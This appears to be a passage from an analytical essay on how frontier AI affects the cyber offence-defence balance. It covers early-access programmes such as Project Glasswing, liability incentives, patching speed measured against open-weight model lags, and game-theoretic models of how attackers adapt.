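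*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* adds two decision-makers, a hacker who chooses how to look for flaws and users who weigh the protection of an update against the effort of installing it. In this game, releasing an update discloses the flaw, and disclosure can be the best policy only if searching for unknown flaws takes the hacker little effort. If searching is hard, an undisclosed flaw may stay hidden. AI makes searching easier, which weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. The game also shows that an incentive for the software maker isn't enough, because users must have a reason to install the update.

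### Who pays for a breach

Existing law often gives software makers only a weak incentive to use a head start. The newsletter Hyperdimensional explains that they still offer software "as is" and disclaim all liability in contracts that customers have to accept. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products, but lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in software development.

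DT Next reports that Australian banks must reimburse customers for fraud that was not the customer's fault, which gives the banks an incentive to find flaws. But when Anthropic first restricted Claude Mythos Preview, several American banks received access, while no bank in Australia, Britain or the rest of Europe was known to have it. Giving early access to organisations that are already liable for fraud losses would combine a head start with an incentive to use it, without a new liability law.

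Making the bank liable does not guarantee that anyone inside it will act. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer of M&T Bank, as saying that most institutions have built nothing to handle the number of flaws that Claude finds. She adds that there is "no clear owner for how quickly something gets fixed". A bank like this might respond to higher liability by buying insurance or hiring lawyers instead of fixing more software.

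Who is liable also matters. In a second paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), the same economist examines how much liability AI providers should bear when attackers, defenders and ordinary productive users all buy the same AI service. If liability raises the price of the service, attackers and defenders both put in less effort. The attack's chance of success and the attacker's profit stay the same, but the target is better off because it spends less. Compensating the target, however, weakens defence and raises the attacker's profit, presumably because a target that expects compensation has less to lose.

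So two measures that are both called liability can interact with a head start in opposite ways. The bank has a stronger reason to use the head start if it must pay for more of the harm, and a weaker one if the AI provider must compensate it. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a policy report, recommends both investing in AI that favours cyber defence and clarifying liability for cyber harms from frontier AI. Whether the two recommendations support each other depends on who would pay whom. One way to keep the defender's incentive would be to compensate injured customers but not a bank that neglected its repairs.

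### Why a firm may turn down a better model

The third view assumes that a firm with good incentives will want to use the best AI available. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* gives a reason for doubt. Its model covers a firm that uses AI for ordinary business and chooses both how widely to deploy it (A) and how much to spend on security (D). The firm's profit is

(q + k)A − A²/2 − [A/(A + D)] × sAq − D.

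Here q is the capability of the AI, k is how ready the organisation is to use it, and s is how severe a breach would be. The first two terms give the productivity gain minus the cost of reorganising work. A/(A + D) is the chance of a breach through the AI systems, and sAq is the damage the breach does. Damage rises with capability because the model assumes that firms give more capable systems more access to data and more authority to act. Better governance of these systems lowers s.

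If sq is greater than 1, the firm's best choices are

D = A(√(sq) − 1) and A = q + k + 1 − 2√(sq).

Security spending therefore rises in proportion to deployment, so the chance of a breach stays at 1/√(sq) however widely the firm deploys. The paper takes relative breach costs from IBM's 2024 figures and sets q and k at 2 to illustrate the results. The last two columns show the firm's total gain from an older system (q = 0.5) and from the better one.

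| Industry | Severity (s) | Deployment | Security spending | Value of older system | Value of better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.71 | 2.62 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 3.42 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | 1.84 | 1.07 | 1.76 | 1.69 |
| Health care | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.50 |

The retailer upgrades, but the bank and the hospital keep the older system because their controls are too weak to contain the better one. The paper calls this the "sandboxing trap". Raising such a firm's liability would increase s and make the upgrade less attractive, unless the firm also improved its controls. A regulator who wanted a bank to use its early access would then have to combine that access with better governance as well as liability.

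Better governance can also increase a firm's expected losses from breaches. We can use the paper's formulas to calculate what happens if the health-care firm improves its controls enough to halve s from 2 to 1. If it changed nothing else, its expected breach losses would fall from 2.00 to 1.00. But AI is now more profitable for the firm, so it deploys AI more than twice as widely (2.17) and cuts security spending to 0.90. Its expected losses rise to 3.07. The firm's profit still rises from 0.50 to 2.36, but others harmed by a breach may be worse off.

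A cap on deployment changes this result. A cap at the original level of 1 does nothing by itself, because the firm doesn't want to deploy more than that. Combined with better governance, it holds expected losses to 1.41 and still lets profit rise to 1.67. The two are strong complements for reducing losses, although profit rises less than it would without the cap.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* recommends a different combination, in which regulators permit wider deployment if firms separate their data, limit what AI systems may do and record what they do. It treats caps on deployment as a fallback for regulators who can't influence firms' defences directly. The case for some intervention is stronger when breaches harm outsiders. If outsiders lose as much as the firm does, a regulator who controls deployment but not security spending would set deployment in financial services at 0.26,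 far below the 1.84 that the firm would choose.

The model has large gaps, most of which the paper acknowledges. It covers a single period with fixed governance, so it compares firms with different controls and does not follow one firm as it improves. Attackers don't respond to anything, and no competitors push a firm to upgrade. Most importantly for a head start, AI does not help with defence in this model. A bank that used Claude Mythos Preview only to examine its own code would become more secure and might need to give it little authority. The sandboxing trap therefore explains slow AI adoption in general better than it explains a refusal to join a defensive programme. There is also no direct measure of how much more authority firms give to more capable systems. A survey the paper cites found that 74% of organisations give AI agents more privileges than they need, but it did not find that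 the problem grows with capability.

### What firms did with a real head start

Project Glasswing offers some evidence on whether firms use early access without new liability rules. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 large American firms that had Claude Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms, and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, although they had many more to fix.

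The firms used their head start even though software makers usually disclaim liability, which is evidence against the strongest version of the third view. But Anthropic had selected some of the world's largest producers of operating systems, browsers, cloud services and security products, whose businesses depend on customers' trust. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, which made searching cheaper. Mosk's comparison cannot show what firms with less to lose would have done, because it does not compare firms with the same access but different incentives. In June 2026 Anthropic expanded access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, which could allow such a comparison if their names became public.

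Independent researchers, who did not have Mythos Preview, also responded to incentives. Many of them earn a bounty for each valid flaw they report. Once teams at the firms with access were finding more flaws, researchers who had worked only on those firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other firms' software. They were no less likely to remain active. The head start therefore also improved scrutiny of software whose makers had no access, but reduced outside scrutiny of software from the firms that did.

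The evidence on attacks is less clear. The share of the selected firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting level of 1.4%. But this share falls whenever disclosures rise and attackers exploit the same number of flaws, and Mosk finds that the number exploited did not change. The extra disclosures apparently gave attackers little help, and the firms probably found many flaws before attackers did, but there is not yet evidence of fewer attacks.

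The figures also don't show whether attackers hurried. Publicly available models were much weaker than Mythos Preview at the time, so most attackers were still shut out, and in Gans's model an attacker who is shut out cannot hurry. A better test would follow exploitation after attackers obtain comparable models. It would also need to track whether and when users install repairs, because Mosk observes their release by software makers but not their installation.

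## Whether defenders can finish before attackers catch up

A head start helps defenders most if they finish their repairs before attackers obtain a substitute model. In Commey's terms, this is a race between the defenders' deployment rate μ and the sophisticated attackers' substitution rate λ_S. Nobody has measured either rate directly. The nearest evidence for λ_S is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, and for μ it is how long repairs take, including in the early-access programmes of 2026.

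### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models since January had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 index points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured the lag on hacking tasks alone and put it at four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

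AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The newest figure is at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag grew after July.

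### Why the lag is only a proxy

These lags are the gaps between model release dates, whereas λ_S describes how soon an attacker has a working substitute. Some attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight release, as the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview showed.

Some attackers can manage with a weaker model than the defenders have. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were already public but had not yet shipped to users. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google has found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into an attack. The defenders' repairs can therefore start a second, much shorter race to get each fix to users before attackers exploit the flaw. This race doesn't depend on when attackers get a model as good as Mythos Preview.

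Attackers may also need longer than the lag suggests. Downloading a model doesn't provide the computing power, tools or skill for a real attack, and AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders. The lag also measures the age of the closed model that an open one has matched, not how far the open one is behind the best closed model today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from a general index. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a GPT model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time scored 60. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

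AISI counts Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has observed. It warns that the lag it measured for open models does not predict whether they will repeat this jump. If they did so after six or seven months, the head start that began in April 2026 would end in October or November.

### Who got early access, and with what money

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that organisations behind widely used software could search it for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) counts 12 companies in the original agreement, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft. The project had about 50 partners by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June it expanded to about 150 more organisations, with a focus on power, water, health care and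 communications, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

Most of the funding took the form of credits for using Anthropic's models, including the $100 million offered to participants. Credits can pay for searching code and drafting patches, but not for a volunteer's time to check the result. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also lists $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund with $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers secure their software. Separately, the Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others made in March 2026 to help maintainers sort incoming reports and fix the flaws.

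OpenAI aimed for broader access with graduated safeguards. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives qualifying defenders tiered access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model enhanced for security work, and it has proposed extending the programme to allied democracies over time. When it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen cyber safeguards through another programme, Daybreak. Ee and Kraprayoon, writing before that announcement, objected that neither company had a concrete strategy for using this access to protect the organisations that most need protection. The evidence below comes mainly from Glasswing because Anthropic keeps a public count of flaws found and repaired.

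### Finding flaws has sped up more than fixing them

The software sector takes about 63 days on average to fix a flaw, according to the security company Edgescan, whose figure Landolt and colleagues use. AI has clearly made finding flaws faster. Within weeks, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic concluded that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch flaws.

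Companies that control both their code and their updates have come closest to repairing flaws as fast as they find them. Anthropic and Mozilla used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla later used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 for a single release, Firefox 150. It fixed 423 security bugs in total in April 2026, roughly as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025.

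These figures show that large companies can repair far more flaws than before. In Mosk's comparison, however, the firms with Mythos Preview did not fix individual reported flaws any faster than before.

Open-source projects have a harder time because the people who receive the reports are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in these projects. The May figures below come from its first Glasswing update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

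| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | not counted | not counted |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting for one nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Reviewers had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws, so most had not reached a maintainer. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

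In May, Anthropic said that patching a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them. The average probably covers only finished repairs, which would leave out the slow ones.

The dashboard allows a rough estimate that includes unfinished repairs. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in the 164 days between the two counts, or about 1,185 a year. The yearly repair rate per open report was therefore 0.79 if 1,499 reports were open throughout, and 0.27 if 4,458 were. The number of open reports was between these two figures for most or all of the period, so the average wait for a patch was between 15 months and almost four years. Some open reports will never need a patch, and Anthropic probably misses some patches that maintainers release without an advisory. Even if half the open reports needed no repair, the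 average wait would be at least seven months, well above 63 days.

### How reliable the counts are

The strongest criticism of Anthropic's figures comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (September 2026), Garrity found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings showed only 202. By November the dashboard's count had risen to 629 but the ledger's only to 217, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The ledger also listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

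The quality of the reports varies too. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity and the maintainers 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

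The two sides disagree mostly about how many serious flaws the programme has found and fixed, but they agree that reviewing the reports delays repairs. In October, Anthropic released a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own project and sort the results themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. Maintainers get reports sooner this way, but they also have to do the checking, and they have the least time for it.

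Waiting is risky because others find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The team behind OpenSSH, which many servers use for remote logins, has repeatedly seen other researchers discover flaws that AI tools had already found. The team now plans to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, Hackaday reports.

### From a patch to a protected machine

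A patch protects users only once they install it. Mozilla can send a Firefox update to hundreds of millions of people, but *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some users update slowly. Organisations with many machines usually test a patch before installing it because patches can cause faults. For example, Microsoft's April 2026 update could send some servers into a restart loop, according to Help Net Security.

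AI-driven discovery of flaws adds to this work. In October 2026 Microsoft released more than 1,400 fixes in one batch, and Hackaday points out that administrators have to test and deploy them all. They can first fix the flaws that attackers are known to use, but this helps only after an attack has begun somewhere.

Some software makers have shortened the earlier steps. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates. If a fix is equally likely to be ready at any point in the cycle, the change cuts its average wait for the next release from about 45 days to 15. Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished reviewing and testing them. Those customers take on the testing themselves, so the time saved depends on how quickly they can do it.

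Anthropic notes on its dashboard that a released patch is not necessarily widely installed. A full measure of μ would have to run from the day defenders get the model to the day most machines are safe, but the published figures stop when the patch is released.

### The race in numbers

Commey's head-start formula turns these speeds into a rough chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute. If the window never closes, that chance is μ/(μ + λ_S). A mean deployment time of 63 days makes μ about 5.8 a year. If attackers take four months on average to find a substitute, λ_S is 3 a year, and if they take seven months, it is about 1.7. The table below is illustrative arithmetic, not a forecast.

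| Average time defenders need | Attackers need 4 months | Attackers need 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| One year | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 15 months (open-source patches, fastest estimate) | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 45 months (open-source patches, slowest estimate) | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The calculation assumes that the open-weight lag equals attackers' average wait, that both rates stay constant, that the two waits are independent, and that defenders and attackers start on the same day. The first row also assumes that deployment consists only of a 63-day repair, with no time for finding the flaw.

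Assuming constant rates pulls every result towards the middle, because it lets some defenders finish in a week and leaves others unfinished after a year. If all attackers took exactly four months, defenders would always win if they all took exactly 63 days and always lose if they all took exactly a year.

The results also cover only one flaw at a time. Suppose a company works on ten flaws at once, and each repair takes 63 days on average, independently of the others. An open-weight release reaches every attacker on the same day, so the company needs to finish all ten repairs by then. The chance of that is 0.26 if attackers need four months on average and 0.45 if they need seven.

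Slowing attackers and speeding up defenders stop being complements once defenders are the faster side, so the two sides' speeds affect the interaction as well as the chance of winning. In the four-month column, if one measure doubles the defenders' speed and another halves the attackers', the interaction is −0.044 for defenders who start at 63 days and +0.021 for those who start at one year. The claim that access limits and defensive work reinforce each other therefore fits volunteer projects and hospitals with slow updates better than it fits Mozilla or Microsoft. Even with both measures, some slow defenders are still likely to lose. Defenders who start at one year go from a 0.25 chance of winning to 0.57, but open-source projects at the slowest estimate go only from 0.08 to 0.26.

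### Why the programmes cannot show an interaction

Calculating an interaction effect requires four results, and Glasswing supplies something close to only one of them, the result with every measure in place. Participants received the model, credits and technical help at about the same time, and many also moved staff onto the work. Mozilla credits its results to a more capable model and to much better techniques for directing models and filtering their output. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* adds that other teams may need to "reprioritize everything else". Nobody can tell from the 271 flaws how many Mozilla would have fixed with the model but no extra staff time, or with extra staff time and an older model.

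Anthropic also chose the participants, and its dashboard has no comparison group. Mosk's study uses the Chinese technology firms without access as a comparison group, but it compares them with firms that received the whole package. Anthropic says that Glasswing prompted many other organisations to search their own code with publicly available models, which makes the effect of early access look smaller than it is.

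One participant, the Apache Software Foundation, has published a narrower comparison. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scans cost about a fifth less when a project had first prepared a reviewed description of the threats it faces. Preparation and access to a model may therefore work better together, but the comparison covers only the cost of scanning, not whether users were safer.

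### A rollout that could

Anthropic cannot review every finding at once, so some open-source projects have to wait anyway. It could decide part of the order by lottery. Projects whose failure would do the most damage would go first, outside the trial. The rest would fall at random into four groups for six months:

- no early scan and no repair support
- an early scan with the restricted model
- repair support, meaning paid time for maintainers and help with testing and releasing patches
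- both

After six months, every project would get both measures. Repair support has to include money to pay people, because credits for the model would mix the two measures again.

At the end of the trial, researchers could scan the first-day version of every project for flaws, using the same model and reviewers. They would then calculate what share of these flaws each project had fixed, and what share of users had installed the fixes. This would be fairer than counting patches, because projects without an early scan receive fewer reports to act on. Researchers would compare the results across the four groups to estimate the interaction.

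The trial would need to be large. Suppose the share of flaws fixed and installed varies between projects with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. An ordinary trial of 680 projects, the number that had received Anthropic's reports by November, would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 6 points for either measure. An interaction would have to be about 13 points for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it. Projects that share code would have to be in the same group, because a fix in one protects the others, and this would make the trial even less precise.

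A phased rollout may be more practical for hospitals and water utilities. Each would start in a randomly chosen month, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison group. Access and repair support would need separate random start dates, because starting both together would again show only their combined effect.

Developers can't randomly assign attackers to a restriction, but the release of a comparable open-weight model reaches attackers everywhere on the same day, so researchers could compare how attacks on the four groups change afterwards. A few hundred projects would have too few successful attacks for this comparison. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 had entered the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited, and Open Source Security (2026) reports that the number exploited was not growing each year. Decoy machines running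 each project's software would give earlier and more frequent signals of attacks. The security company GreyNoise already runs such decoys, and in November they recorded a group attacking through a newly disclosed OpenSSH flaw.

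## Whether attackers' responses magnify or cancel the gain

Commey's head-start formula treats the contest as over once one side has what it needs. Real attackers and defenders keep adjusting for years.

After a measure improves security, attackers and defenders adjust, and their adjustments can enlarge the first gain (a reinforcing loop). Early repairs leave attackers fewer openings, so attacks become less rewarding and some attackers give up. Defenders then spend less time on incidents and more on repairs. The adjustments can also shrink the gain (a balancing loop). Attackers may turn to other targets or spend more on their tools, and defenders who feel safe may spend less on defence.

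A forecast that leaves out such responses can be badly wrong. A forum post, *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, gives the example of accurate long-range rifles, which let an assassin shoot at a president from half a kilometre away. Someone who assumed that bodyguards would not change their methods would have predicted many more assassinations, but bodyguards can adapt. An interaction effect calculated with behaviour held fixed can be wrong for the same reason.

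### Attackers who can give up

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) model a race between an attacker and a defender to find one flaw. The defender first chooses how fast to search for it and how fast to clean up after a break-in. The attacker sees these choices, then decides how much search effort to pay for up front. If the attacker searches at rate x and the defender at rate m, the attacker finds the flaw first with probability x/(x + m), and then profits from the break-in until the defender finishes cleaning up.

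When the attacker chooses the most profitable effort, the chance of a break-in is

1 − √(mk/θ),

where k is the clean-up rate. θ is the attacker's profit per unit of time inside the system, multiplied by the search rate that one unit of effort buys and divided by the cost of that unit. If mk is at least θ, an attack isn't worth starting.

Majumdar and Chavan set m and k to 1 and θ to 4 in their baseline. Suppose access limits halve attackers' search rate per unit of effort, and better tools double the defender's search rate.

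| Chance of a break-in | Attacker's effort stays fixed | Attacker adjusts effort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Access limits only | 0.333 | 0.293 |
| Faster defensive search only | 0.333 | 0.293 |
| Both | 0.200 | 0 |
| **Interaction (break-ins prevented)** | **−0.033** | **+0.086** |

The measures overlap slightly if the attacker's effort is fixed, but the measures are complements if the attacker can adjust it. Such an attacker cuts effort by 17% in response to either measure alone and gives up if both are in force.

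The same loop can also make the overlap much larger. If the attacker's profit is half as big, either measure is enough to stop the attack, so adding the other prevents nothing more. Each measure prevents 0.293 alone and the pair also prevents 0.293, so the interaction is −0.293. If effort were fixed, the interaction would be only −0.043.

These results depend on three assumptions: the attacker sees the defences before investing, pays for the whole search in advance, and has no other target. An attacker who can stop paying when the race ends may hurry instead, as in Gans's model.

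Defenders respond to the price of each kind of protection too. If clean-up becomes cheaper, the defender in this model buys more of it and searches less. As long as the defender pays for extra capacity in both search and clean-up, and attacks continue, the chance of a break-in stays the same and only its duration falls. In one example, letting the defender invest in faster clean-up as well as search cuts the expected time under attackers' control from 0.58 to 0.25 units, but the chance of a break-in is 0.58 either way. A regulator who only counted break-ins could therefore conclude that a subsidy for incident response had no benefit.

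Access limits can also change how much protection is worth buying. In the baseline, stopping attacks altogether is the defender's cheapest option only if an extra unit of search speed costs at most 1 or an extra unit of clean-up speed costs at most 0.25. If access limits halve attackers' search productivity, these maximum costs rise to 2 and 1.

### Attackers who can go elsewhere

An attacker who gives up on one target may choose another. Suppose an attacker can target one of two equally valuable firms, each with a 0.5 chance of success. Better defence at either firm lowers the chance of success there to 0.333.

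| Chance that the attack succeeds | Attacker always chooses firm A | Attacker chooses the weaker firm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm defended | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Only A defended | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Only B defended | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Both defended | 0.333 | 0.333 |

If the attacker always chooses A, the interaction between the two firms' defences is zero. If the attacker can switch, defending one firm achieves nothing overall and defending both prevents 0.167, so the defences are complements. A programme that protects only selected firms can look successful in those firms' figures while attacks move to other firms.

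Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that if attackers choose the target with the highest expected value, firms spend too much on private defence, because part of its benefit to each firm comes from diverting attacks to other firms. They also spend too little on sharing warning signs, which helps everyone. Bono offers this as an economic argument and does not derive it from a model with many defenders.

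Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach the opposite conclusion about private prevention. In their model, a break-in at one financial firm can spread to connected firms, so each firm's prevention also protects its neighbours and firms buy too little of it. In an illustrative network of 200 firms, requiring the best level of prevention lowers expected harm by 39%. Bono's conclusion applies to an attacker who chooses between victims, while Nagaraj and Lee's applies to an attack that spreads from victim to victim.

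Attackers can also keep the same target but change their method. In another part of their analysis, Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between methods that defenders can detect and methods that they can't. In their example, using AI for detection eliminates the detectable harm but multiplies the irreversible harm by 2.7. Using the same AI to remove dangerous capabilities from the system, such as the power to make irreversible payments, reduces the irreversible harm to zero.

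The result for detection depends on attackers never reducing their total effort. That assumption fits a state agency with a particular target better than a criminal looking for easy money. Bono similarly distinguishes attackers after an extremely valuable target, who may respond to good detection with simpler and less powerful attacks but are unlikely to give up.

The independent researchers in Mosk's study moved to other firms' software, which shows that skilled searchers can change targets. But this is weak evidence about attackers, because criminals look for money or secrets rather than the bounties that researchers look for.

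### When AI wears down the defence

AI can make attacks stronger, and it can also help attackers get around particular defences. Bono's model separates these effects. The chance of a breach is

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)].

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side invests in AI, and d is the defender's investment in AI. The number h starts at 1 and rises as attackers invest, which Bono calls amplification. The number δ is the effectiveness of each unit of defensive AI. Erosion is the fall in δ as attackers learn to evade that AI, and the "adversarial discount" is the share of effectiveness lost this way. The term s measures how well the defender can process warning signs such as unusual logins.

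Bono then compares what an extra unit of investment does for each side. The ratio of the attacker's effect on q to the defender's is

R = h′(1 + δds)/(hδs) + |δ′|d/δ,

where a prime means the rate of change as attackers invest more. The first term comes from amplification and the second from erosion. If R is below 1, an extra unit of defensive AI does more to lower the chance of a breach than an extra unit of offensive AI does to raise it.

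Both terms grow with d. Suppose attackers have not yet invested, δ and s are 1, and a small investment would strengthen attacks and weaken defences at a rate of 50% per unit. R is then 0.5 if the defender has no AI and 2.5 if it has two units. More defence still makes a breach less likely, but it also gives attackers more to wear down, so their next unit of investment becomes relatively more effective.

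### Do limits on attackers make defence worth more?

Bono doesn't ask this question, but the formula for q answers it. An extra unit of defence lowers the chance of a breach by

M = q₀(1 − q₀)hδs/Φ²,

where Φ is the denominator of q. As attackers get more AI, h rises and δ falls, and both changes also affect Φ. Taking the logarithm of M and differentiating it with respect to attackers' AI investment gives

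(h′/h)(1 − 2q) − (|δ′|/δ)[1 − 2(1 − q)w],

where w = δds/(1 + δds) is the share of the defender's total resistance that comes from AI. If this expression is negative, AI in attackers' hands lowers the value of defence, so limiting it raises that value and the two measures are complements. If it is positive, they overlap.

If AI only strengthens attacks, the second term disappears, and limits raise the value of defence only when a breach is more likely than not. If AI only wears down defences, limits raise the value of defence unless the defender is already well protected and most of that protection comes from AI.

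The next table uses larger changes. Attacks succeed 20% of the time before either side has AI, and the defensive investment raises ds from 0 to 2.

| What attackers' AI does | Breaches prevented by defence if attackers have AI | Breaches prevented by defence if they don't | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the strength of attacks | 0.190 | 0.123 | −0.067 |
| Makes defensive AI 75% less effective | 0.057 | 0.123 | +0.066 |
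| Both | 0.083 | 0.123 | +0.040 |

If attacks succeeded 80% of the time before either side had AI, the interaction in the first row would be +0.067. So whether access limits support defensive spending depends on what attackers use the AI for, as well as on whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

The defender's response then enlarges or reduces the gain. Suppose s is 1 and an investment of 2 units was the defender's best choice against attackers with AI, which leaves a breach chance of 0.143 in each of the first two rows. If AI only strengthens attacks, withholding it lowers that chance to 0.077 at first. But defence is now worth less, so the defender cuts its investment to 1.22 units and the chance rises to 0.101, which undoes more than a third of the reduction. If AI only wears down defences, withholding it makes defence worth more, so the defender raises its investment to 2.25 units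 and the chance falls to 0.071 instead of 0.077. A defender thus has reason to invest less when measures overlap and more when they are complements.

Attackers' responses are less regular. In Bono's middle case, the first increases in defence lead attackers to invest more in AI, because they now have defences to wear down. Larger increases make attacks so unlikely to succeed that investment falls again. Attackers abandon AI at a moderate level of defence if it erodes defences only weakly, while both sides keep spending heavily if the erosion is strong.

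### Many ways in

Most organisations have several attack surfaces, such as email, cloud accounts and staff laptops. In Bono's model, a security team with a fixed amount of attention has less for each surface as the number of surfaces, N, grows. If the team can't use a warning from one surface to protect another, the starting value of R is proportional to N, but if every warning helps equally on all surfaces, R doesn't depend on N.

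Partial sharing helps a lot. With ten surfaces and fully diluted attention, R is 10 times its single-surface value without sharing. It falls to 5.3 times if a warning is 10% as useful on other surfaces as on its own, and to 1.8 times if it is 50% as useful. The chance of a breach on at least one surface still rises with the number of surfaces. Bono takes the ability to share warnings as given and leaves out its cost, so the model can't be used to work out how much sharing is worthwhile, only how much it helps.

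### When defensive spending is too small

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, growing effort on both sides favours attack at first and defence later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. At low levels of effort, attackers use extra effort to reach places that defenders have missed, but at high levels defenders have covered almost everything.

Garfinkel and Dafoe compare a small defensive budget to a wall along half of a border. An invader can go round it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as effective. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and the German army exploited the gap in the Second World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that doubling both sides' resources would have favoured the defence. They consider the same pattern more likely in defence against drone swarms than in missile defence.

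Suppose an attacker finds ten software flaws and needs only one that still works, and the defender has repaired some share of all flaws, independently of which ones the attacker finds. Raising that share from 50% to 70% lowers the chance of a successful attack by only 0.027, while raising it further to 90% lowers the chance by another 0.320.

Limits that cut the number of flaws an attacker finds from ten to five lower the probability that at least one is usable by 0.030 if the defender has repaired 50% of flaws, and by 0.242 if it has repaired 90%. The interaction between the limits and the extra repairs is therefore +0.212. But if harm depends on how many usable flaws the attacker has, the expected number falls from 5 to 2.5 with limits alone, to 1 with the extra repairs alone and to 0.5 with both. Together the measures then remove 4.5 flaws, two fewer than the sum of their separate reductions.

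A small budget may therefore do more good if it brings a few critical systems close to full coverage than if it is spread thinly. This works only if attackers cannot get the same result from an unprotected system.

### Whether an early lead lasts

In Bono's model, a head start brings no permanent advantage if there is only one point at which neither side wants to change its investment, because both sides reach that point wherever they begin. A defender who starts late suffers more breaches on the way but ends up in the same position. There is at most one such point with both sides investing if attackers' AI brings diminishing gains in attack strength and does not wear down defences too quickly. If it wears them down faster, there can be several such points, and an early lead might then decide which one the two sides reach.

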